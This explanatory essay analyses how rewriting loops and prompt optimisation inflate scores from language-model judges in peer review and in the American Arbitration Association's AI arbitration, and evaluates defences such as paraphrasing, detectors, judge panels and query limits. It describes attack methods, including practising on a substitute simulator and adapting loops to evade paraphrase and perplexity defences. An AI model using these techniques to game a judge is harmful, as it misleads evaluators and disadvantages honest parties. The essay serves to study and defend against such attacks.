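An experiment could settle the matter by running both attacks on the same texts and judges, with equal numbers of queries, and then scoring the originals and the highest-scoring versions again. Until then, Kaneko's result is the better guide if an author is rewording a weak text, and BITE's result is more relevant if the author is decorating a good one.

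### Practising on a lenient judge

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines answers to legal exam questions, which are closer to the writing that parties submit in a dispute. It uses LEXam, a collection of 2,841 open questions from law examinations at Swiss universities, in English and German. The study optimised the instructions a model receives before it answers, rather than repeatedly rewriting a finished answer.

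They used two judges, which marked answers from 0 to 100. Qwen3-32B was the lenient one. With the benchmark's original instructions, its average marks for the four answering models were between 1 and 6 points higher than those of the stricter DeepSeek-V3. The search ran for six rounds with a method called ProTeGi, which uses written criticism:

1. The answering model answers 60 questions four times each, and the judge marks the answers.
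2. The same model looks at answers that scored worse than under the original instructions, writes down what went wrong and edits the instructions.
3. The judge marks answers to 240 other questions, again four times each, under the edited instructions.
4. The instructions with the highest average go into the next round.

Even with one candidate per round, this takes at least 6 × (240 + 960) = 7,200 queries. The final test used the remaining 2,541 questions, so lucky scores during the search do not inflate the results. The table shows the gain in points over the original instructions.

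| Answering model | Strict judge, tuned on strict | Strict judge, tuned on lenient | Lenient judge, tuned on lenient | Lenient judge, tuned on strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 | 5.45 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 | 6.51 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 12.06 | 6.74 | 5.77 |
| Average | 4.22 | 6.66 | 5.73 | 3.07 |

Every set of instructions also raised the scores from the judge that was not used in the search. More surprisingly, for three of the four models, instructions found using the lenient judge worked better on the strict judge than instructions found using the strict judge itself.

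Elganayni and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of criticism each judge's marks led to. The strict judge's marks led to prohibitions, such as "Exclude unmentioned factual elements", and to advice that was useful only for particular questions. One set of instructions repeatedly mentioned general partnerships, and another included a warning against straying from one article of the criminal code to two others. The lenient judge's marks led to general frameworks, such as an answer that moves from an overview through the legal basis and the analysis to a conclusion, and that may leave out sections the question does not need.

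This explanation is plausible, but the instructions from the lenient judge may simply be better, since they scored higher on average with both judges. The two judges also differ in more than severity, because different companies built them, and each combination of model and judge had only one search. Repeating the experiment with several lenient and several strict judges would show whether leniency explains the difference. The marks also came from language models, so higher marks do not establish that a law professor would have graded the answers higher.

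Elganayni and colleagues tried practising on several judges at once, which might work best if judges have different quirks. They used one answering model and three judges, and counted only the lowest of the three marks. The gain was 0.79 points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty. The resulting instructions then gained 0.99 points with the lenient judge and lost 0.78 with the strict one. Taking the lowest mark is unusual, though, and an average might have guided the search better.

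### How the AI arbitrator reaches a decision

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a neutral person decide it outside the courts, usually with binding effect. The American Arbitration Association, a large not-for-profit organisation that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The system was first offered for two-party construction disputes that needed no witnesses, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Dechert, a law firm, calls the system the first of its kind. The association now also offers it for commercial disputes, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page.

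The current procedure follows the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which took effect on 18 February:

1. The claimant files a short description of the dispute online and pays $2,500. The case goes ahead under these rules only if the other party agrees.
2. The claimant submits a written statement with evidence and legal authorities. The respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. Each has ten business days, and a respondent with a counterclaim may reply once more.
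3. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and authorities, and the parties comment on the summaries.
4. The AI analyses the key issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award. It is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments.

The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster, and a party can have that person replaced by objecting on grounds such as bias.

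A party cannot run a rewriting loop against this system within a case. The American Arbitration Association shows parties only the final award, not the analysis of key issues or the draft award. A party may then request corrections of clerical, typographical and calculation errors, but not a new decision on the claim. The claimant can write again in the reply, but without any sign of how the AI assessed the first submission. Even if the association allowed anyone to file the same claim repeatedly, making a new filing for each query would cost $65,000 for BITE's 26 queries and $5.12 million for Kaneko's 2,048.

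The summaries do provide a little feedback. A contractor can see whether the AI understood its argument that the customer was at fault for a delay under the contract, but not whether the AI accepted it. If the summary omits the argument, the contractor can have it corrected. This is a legitimate use of feedback and would improve the decision. A party could also try to reargue its case in its comments, which the human arbitrator can read.

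### How much the human review can catch

The American Arbitration Association describes the AI's role in two slightly different ways. Under its rules, both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision in the case". In its answers to common questions, the association says the tool makes no case decisions on its own. Both descriptions can be accurate only if the human arbitrator considers the case independently before signing.

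According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the human arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting the AI's errors. In Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, lawyers object that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft. The association advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent. Some of that presumably comes from arbitrators spending less time on each case, which would leave them less time for checking.

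If a party has used a rewriting loop on its submission, human review adds another judge that the party has not tested the text on. A human arbitrator who read the submissions first would probably ignore features that exploit an AI judge, such as headings and padding, but not persuasion. An arbitrator who starts with the AI's draft award may never see those features, because the draft shows only a conclusion in the party's favour and the reasons for it. To notice the problem, the arbitrator would have to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

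Other institutions have focused on human arbitrators who use AI as an aid. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, notes in a February 2026 overview that the London Court of International Arbitration has no official code on AI, while Ciarb, the professional body for arbitrators, stresses in a guide that arbitrators must keep their independent judgment. An optimised submission could still affect a human arbitrator's decision through an AI-written summary, but the parties might not know which model wrote the summary, or whether the arbitrator used one at all.

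A rewriting loop would be easier to run against an AI mediator than against an AI arbitrator, because mediation usually involves several exchanges. A party could try an argument, see how the proposed settlement changes and adjust the next message, using the proposed sum as the score. But a mediator only helps the parties reach a settlement and can't impose one. The opponent can reject any proposal, which limits what a party gains by swaying the mediator. These are inferences from how mediation works, as none of the experiments on rewriting loops discussed here involved a mediator or an arbitrator.

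### A practice version of the same arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association also has a product, the *Resolution Simulator*, that could serve as a substitute judge. One party uploads the materials for both sides, checks the issues and summaries the AI has identified, and receives an analysis of each issue with a simulated decision. No human arbitrator takes part, and the result is not binding. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March that the simulator uses "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator".

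The simulator seems to have launched later than planned. In April, Dechert expected it in June, but the association's page gives August as the launch month. The March announcement covered only construction disputes, while Dechert expected the simulator to cover commercial disputes as well.

A loop with the simulator would be straightforward. Suppose a builder claims $80,000 for extra work. The first simulated decision awards $40,000 because the builder never proved that the customer had approved one part of the work. The builder finds the email with the approval, adds it and runs the simulation again, and the award rises to $60,000. The builder then writes a warmer opening and adds more headings, and the award rises to $64,000. The builder can use the award as a finely graded score and the stated reasons to decide what to change. Adding the email is a real improvement, but the last $4,000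 could be due to persuasion, an exploit or chance.

Each run takes some work because the user has to review the AI's summaries. The association's description of the tool mentions no limit on the number of runs.

Dechert recommends using the simulator for trial runs of a party's submissions, and the American Arbitration Association lists testing of strategies among its uses. Dechert also advises writing for "AI readability", with clear headings, logically ordered exhibits and concise statements, which is sound advice for human readers too. Lawyers have good reasons to rehearse a case before a neutral audience, and a rehearsal that reveals a missing document also helps the final decision-maker.

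It is unknown how much of a gain on the simulator would carry over to a real case. More should carry over than between judges from different companies, because the simulator and the arbitrator share their reasoning system. An ordinary chatbot resembles the arbitrator less, since the association trained its arbitrator on its own past construction awards. Even the simulator differs from a real case, because updates may change one system before the other, a human arbitrator reviews the draft in a real case, and the simulator's user has to supply the opponent's case.

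Users can deceive themselves in that last task. A builder who writes a weak defence for the customer will get an encouraging result that is a poor guide to the real case. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* warns that people who confuse the two products will expect things that neither can deliver.

The order of the filings affects this problem. The claimant has to guess the defence when writing the first submission, but the respondent can upload that submission to the simulator and optimise an answer to it. The claimant can then optimise a reply to that answer in the same way. Ten business days is enough time for dozens of runs.

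### When both sides run a loop

So far only one party has optimised its text. If both optimise theirs, their gains partly cancel, because a decision depends on how the two cases compare.

Suppose a fair judge would give the tenant's case 6 and the landlord's 5, and the side with the higher score wins. A rewriting loop adds an average of 2 points without improving the case, with a standard deviation of 1, and the two sides' gains are independent. If only the landlord runs a loop, the landlord wins when the gain exceeds 1 point. If both do, the landlord must gain over 1 point more than the tenant, and the difference between their gains averages 0, with a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The last column assumes that both parties practised on a substitute judge and that half of every gain transfers to the arbitrator.

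| Who runs a loop | Landlord wins wrongly, full gain | Landlord wins wrongly, half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% |
| Only the tenant | under 1% | under 1% |
| Only the landlord | 84% | 50% |
| Both | 24% | 8% |

Running a loop improves the landlord's chances whatever the tenant does. The tenant has the stronger case, so they win if neither side runs a loop and need one only if the landlord does. When both run a loop, chance decides some cases, so the outcome is less fair than when neither does, but still much fairer than when only the landlord does.

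The result depends heavily on the assumption that the loops are equally good. If the tenant's free chatbot adds only half a point on average while the landlord's loop still adds 2 points, the landlord wins 64 per cent of the time. Errors become rarer if a judge exploit helps both texts by similar amounts. If the loops are equally good and their gains have a correlation of 0.8, the landlord wins only about 6 per cent of the time.

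This calculation leaves out real improvement in the parties' arguments. If both parties practise on a judge, they may find evidence they had overlooked and answer each other's best points, which would make the correct decision easier to see. Experiments on debate between language models support this possibility.

The best-known one is Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and which quotations were marked as really appearing in the text. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. For human judges, the 88 per cent with a debate compared with 60 per cent without either.

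The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, partly by having them write several arguments and using a language model to pick the most convincing. This resembles optimising against a judge, yet the judges became more accurate. A debater defending the right answer can usually find better quotations than one defending the wrong answer, so extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more. The experiment used models from 2023 and earlier, and both debaters improved together.

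*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) later tested debate on a wider range of tasks. It again found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller. Debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed.

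An AI arbitrator falls between these cases. It can read every document in the file, so it depends less on the parties' quotations than Khan and colleagues' judges did. However, the parties know things about the building work or the carpet that no document records, and nobody marks their statements about these as verified. The American Arbitration Association's rules restrict both the AI and the human arbitrator to what the parties have submitted. If the tenant's rewritten statement cites an inventory and the tenant attaches it, the landlord can check the signature and object. But if both parties only describe the carpet from memory, the party with the better rewriting loop may win.

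## Which defences reduce the gain, and what do they cost honest authors?

To defend against repeated rewriting, a conference or an arbitration service that uses a language-model judge can change or screen the text before the judge reads it, change the judge, or limit the scores and comments that authors get back. The defence has to work against authors who know about it. In most published tests, the attacker model optimised its text against an unprotected judge, and researchers turned on the defence only afterwards. These results probably overstate how well the defences work, because a model that rewrites against the protected judge can search for changes that still raise the score.

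### Rewriting every submission

Kaneko's attack depends partly on exact wording, so a conference could weaken it by paraphrasing every abstract before review. In Kaneko's tests, paraphrasing the abstract removed part of the gain. A conference would not know which passage an author had optimised, so Kaneko also paraphrased between one and ten random paragraphs outside the abstract. This lowered the score less than paraphrasing the abstract did, but each additional paragraph lowered it further.

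Some of the drop may come from lucky scores that would fall in any second review. Luck doesn't explain why more paraphrasing lowered the score further, but the paraphrases may have made the papers worse. Testing the defence on papers that nobody had optimised would show whether it does. For abstracts the harm seems small, since plain paraphrases of the original abstracts scored slightly higher than the originals.

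An attacker who expects this defence can optimise for it. Kaneko's loop already takes eight scores for each candidate. It could instead paraphrase each candidate eight times, score each paraphrase once, and keep the candidates whose paraphrases score well on average. This would need no extra queries to the judge.

Yang and colleagues tested a stronger version against BITE. A helper model rewrote every answer to remove stylistic elements before the judge saw it.

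| Questions and judging | Original answer, before and after rewriting | BITE's answer, before and after rewriting | BITE's lead, before and after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | 6.35, 6.29 | 8.55, 6.67 | 2.20, 0.38 |
| Arena-Hard, pointwise | 6.09, 5.45 | 8.50, 5.51 | 2.41, 0.06 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | −0.83, −0.95 | 0.27, −0.92 | 1.10, 0.03 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | −1.00, −1.14 | 0.55, −1.07 | 1.55, 0.07 |

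The rewriting removed between 83 and 98 per cent of BITE's average lead, more than any other defence in the study. Part of this reduction again comes from the loss of lucky scores. After rewriting, the standard deviation of scores on AlpacaEval was 2.63 for the original answers and 0.92 for BITE's, which means that far fewer of BITE's answers can have scored very badly. The attack may therefore still help an author whose text would otherwise have failed.

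The rewriting defence lowered the scores of honest answers by 0.06 points on AlpacaEval and 0.64 on Arena-Hard. An equal loss for everyone would not change the ranking, but an author who used headings to organise a complicated answer would lose more than one who didn't need them. Yang and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for peer review, because rewriting can distort a normal text and requires an extra model call. In a legal dispute, a small change of wording could alter a claim. It would be safer to give the language-model judge a neutral summary that both parties had checked.

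### Screening for manipulated texts

A platform could instead try to detect optimised texts and reject them. Kaneko found that the AI reviewer's reviews had slightly higher perplexity when a paper's score had risen more, and suggests using this as a warning sign. But this result comes from comparing reviews of the optimised and original papers, and a conference has only the submitted version. Kaneko reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. An attacker who receives the reviews could also calculate their perplexity and discard any candidate that raises it.

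Detectors built for prompt injection do not recognise ordinary prose as an attack. In Yang and colleagues' study, one from OpenAI flagged all the prompt injections and none of the answers rewritten by BITE. The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini read the judge's explanations and flag those that focused heavily on style. It flagged explanations for unaltered answers more often than those for BITE's, by 80.8 to 79.5 per cent on AlpacaEval and 6.4 to 2.8 per cent on Arena-Hard.

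Li and colleagues used RobustJudge to compare eight defences on machine translation. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded against each defence and what the paper calls benign utility. For the three detectors, marked with an asterisk, this is the share of clean texts that the detector accepted. For the other defences, it measures how little the defence changed the judge's scores for clean texts.

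| Defence | Mechanism | Attacks that still succeed | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenisation | Splits words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Windowed perplexity* | Rejects texts with an improbable passage | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language-model detector* | Asks a model whether the text is an attack | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Perplexity* | Rejects texts that are improbable as a whole | 27.7% | 43.3% |
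| StruQ (adapted) | Separates instructions from the submission | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Delimiters | Mark where the submission starts and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Added instruction | Reinforces the judge's instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Sandwich | Puts instructions on both sides of the submission | 63.8% | 92.2% |

Re-tokenisation breaks up the exact strings that some attacks rely on, but it also makes honest translations hard for the judge to assess. The language-model detector keeps the judge more useful, but it rejected one honest text in three, and its acceptance rate varied between the six language directions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

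Li and colleagues combine the two measures by averaging the share of successful attacks and the share of lost utility. The language-model detector does best, at 30.3 per cent. But their figures imply that about 59.7 per cent of attacks succeeded with no defence. If an unprotected judge has full utility, its combined risk is

*(59.7 + 0) / 2 = 29.9 per cent*

By this measure, using no defence is slightly better than using any of the eight. The measure gives a rejected honest text the same weight as a successful attack, which may be too much weight for a leaderboard and too little for a court.

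These results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against a rewriting loop that produces credible prose. Li and colleagues do not name the attacks included in the averages, and none of their attacks adapted to a defence. Some of the attacks in RobustJudge are fixed templates, which a detector can learn to recognise. The last four defences in the table protect the judge's instructions, so they do nothing against a submission whose only change is better-sounding sentences. A loop can also easily avoid a perplexity filter by applying one to its own rewrites, as Kaneko's does.

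### Correcting the judge's score

Style control leaves the text alone and adjusts the score. A regression estimates how much each surface feature, such as length or the number of headings, contributes to the judge's scores across many answers. If an answer with score *s* has features *f₁* to *fₘ*, and the regression gives them the weights *β₁* to *βₘ*, then

*adjusted score = s − (β₁f₁ + … + βₘfₘ)*

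In the deposit example, the last round added headings and a summary, and the score rose from 7 to 8. Suppose the edit added three headings and 60 words, and the regression attributes 0.1 points to each heading and 0.005 to each word. The headings and the added length then account for 0.3 points each, which reduces the gain from 1 point to 0.4. The same adjustment would deduct 0.3 points from a tenant who used 60 more words to describe new evidence.

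In pointwise judging, style control left BITE's lead on AlpacaEval at 2.19 points and reduced its lead on Arena-Hard from 2.41 to 2.19. With a non-linear model that included all 18 style features, the leads were 2.16 and 2.17, respectively. Yang and colleagues conclude that BITE exploits subtler biases than these features capture. The correction would also not remove any part of the gain that came from luck or a better answer, since neither depends on formatting. An attacker who knows which features the regression includes can switch to others, such as an invented reference.

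### Changing the judge's instructions

Yang and colleagues also wrote three versions of the judge's prompt and picked one at random in each round. BITE's average gain fell by 43 per cent, from 3.11 to 1.77 points. This is better evidence than most, because the attack ran against the protected judge and could adapt to it. The changing prompt makes it harder to tell whether a score rose because of an edit or because that round used a prompt that gives higher scores. An attacker could average several scores for each edit, but would need more queries. Honest authors face the same variation, and a text could pass under one version and fail under another unless the platform averages the scores from all three for the final decision.

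A better fixed prompt can also help. Li and colleagues optimised the judge's instructions against one injection template and tested them in pairwise judging against three. Compared with the starting prompt, the optimised one lowered the attacks' average success rate from 61.7 to 17.5 per cent with Mistral-7B as the judge, and from 15.4 to 3.6 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B. But it raised the rate from 2.1 to 6.1 per cent with OpenChat-3.5, the judge used in the search. These attacks were fixed, whereas a rewriting loop would get feedback from whichever prompt the judge used.

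Comparing a submission with more rivals also seems to help. With three candidates instead of two, the altered text came first much less often, though a judge choosing at random would also pick it less often, a third of the time rather than half.

### Judge panels

A panel of different models makes it harder to exploit one judge's quirks. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested panels of three, five and seven models that decided by majority vote, or by the median for numerical scores. The attacks were prompt injections, including some that an evolutionary search had refined with feedback from the judge. An attack counted as a success if it changed the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison.

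The largest reported reduction is for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model and the most vulnerable judge in the study. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis that builds on the same work, reports that the attack success rate fell from 73.8 per cent against Gemma alone to 19.3 per cent against a panel of seven judges. Some of this drop comes from replacing a weak judge with stronger ones, since the same kind of search succeeded in 45.7 per cent of cases against GPT-4 alone. All these judges are now old, and injected instructions may carry over from one model to another differently from persuasive prose.

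Adding judges helps only if most of them resist the attack. Suppose an edit fools each of seven judges independently with probability *p*. The probability that it fools a majority is

*P = Σ C(7, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, for k from 4 to 7*

where *C(7, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of seven. If *p* is 30 per cent, *P* is 13 per cent. If *p* is 73.8 per cent, as for Gemma, *P* is 92 per cent, and the panel does worse than a single judge. Maloyan accordingly attributes the improvement over Gemma to the differences between the models in the panel.

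A panel of judges protects better against biases peculiar to one model than against biases that real judges share, such as the one towards longer texts, because a majority vote can't correct a bias that every member has. Yang, Sha and colleagues, whose loop reframes whole papers, found the weakness it exploits across several reviewer models and review templates, and call it structural.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that three language models reviewed every submission to the conference, and that their scores had an average correlation of 0.48. Some correlation is desirable, because good reviewers should agree about which papers are strong, so we can't tell from scores alone how independent a panel's errors are. The organisers also used human reviews in their final decisions, and authors can't practise on human reviewers as easily.

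Stricter voting rules make attacks harder, but they also make it harder for honest authors to get sound work accepted. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies panels that accept database code only if every judge agrees. If each judge independently accepts a sound text 90 per cent of the time, three judges all accept it in 73 per cent of cases and seven in 48 per cent. An edit that fools each judge 45.7 per cent of the time would fool all three in 10 per cent of cases and all seven in fewer than 1 per cent. Maloyan and Namiot required 60 per cent agreement, or five votes out of seven, so a four-to-three split leaves an honest author without a decision.

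An attacker who can query the panel can run the rewriting loop against its combined score. The platform must then make seven calls per query instead of one, which is a reason to limit queries too. To check facts, Li and colleagues recommend adding tests that do not depend on a judge's impression, such as running the code.

### Limiting the feedback

The platform can remove the attacker's gain from lucky scores by ignoring all practice scores and scoring the final text afresh. This doesn't lower honest authors' scores on average, but it leaves the rest of the attacker's gain in place. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that papers with rewritten abstracts received more consistent recommendations across repeated AI reviews.

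Limiting queries to the judge restricts the search for higher-scoring edits. With a limit of five scored drafts, BITE could not try each of its eight edits once, and Kaneko's loop could not finish scoring a single candidate. Honest authors would lose little, since in several experiments most of the improvement came in the first rounds. But a query limit can't stop a model from rewriting the text before the first query, and that first rewrite achieves most of the gain from plain rewriting. An attacker can also open more accounts or practise on a substitute judge, and part of the gain may transfer to the real one.

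Coarser scores give the attacker model less information per query, but they don't stop a loop that has enough queries. BITE still made gains when it received only wins, ties and losses, and averaging repeated scores restores some of the lost detail. Coarse scores therefore work best with a tight query limit. However, honest authors who improve a text slightly may see no change in their score.

Delays limit rounds more than queries. If a platform returned scores once a week, BITE's 25 rounds would take about 25 weeks. Kaneko's 2,048 queries would take only about 32 weeks, because all 64 queries in a round can run at the same time. The five-round attack on abstracts would take about five weeks. Honest authors would also have to wait, which is hard to justify when a party has ten business days to reply.

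Withholding the written critique is a worse trade-off. BITE and Kaneko's loop use only scores, so it would not affect them. It would affect the loop built by Yang, Sha and colleagues, which uses the text of reviews, and authors who revise repeatedly in response to AI reviews, as simulated in *Review Arcade* (2026). Honest authors would lose the comments that point out a missing document or an unclear argument. A platform could instead return the comments without a score. The attacker model would then have to estimate from the comments whether a draft had improved, which is possible but less precise.

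Another defence is to give the loop false feedback. *D-Judge* (2026) distorted the feedback used by loops that try to break chatbots' safety rules, which made those loops less effective. A conference or an arbitrator could hardly do the same, because false feedback would mislead honest authors about their own work.

A limit on resubmissions would restrict authors who use each rejection as feedback. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated this process with AI reviewers. After one revision based on the reviews, the average score of rejected papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for those written by people and from 5.79 to 6.09 for those written by language models. Some of this rise will be regression to the mean, and some may be real improvement. The AI reviewers had accepted every paper by a language model after two rounds of revision, but had still not accepted 5 per cent of the papers by people after five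 rounds. The study did not test a limit, but in its simulation a limit of two resubmissions would have blocked some papers by people and none by language models.
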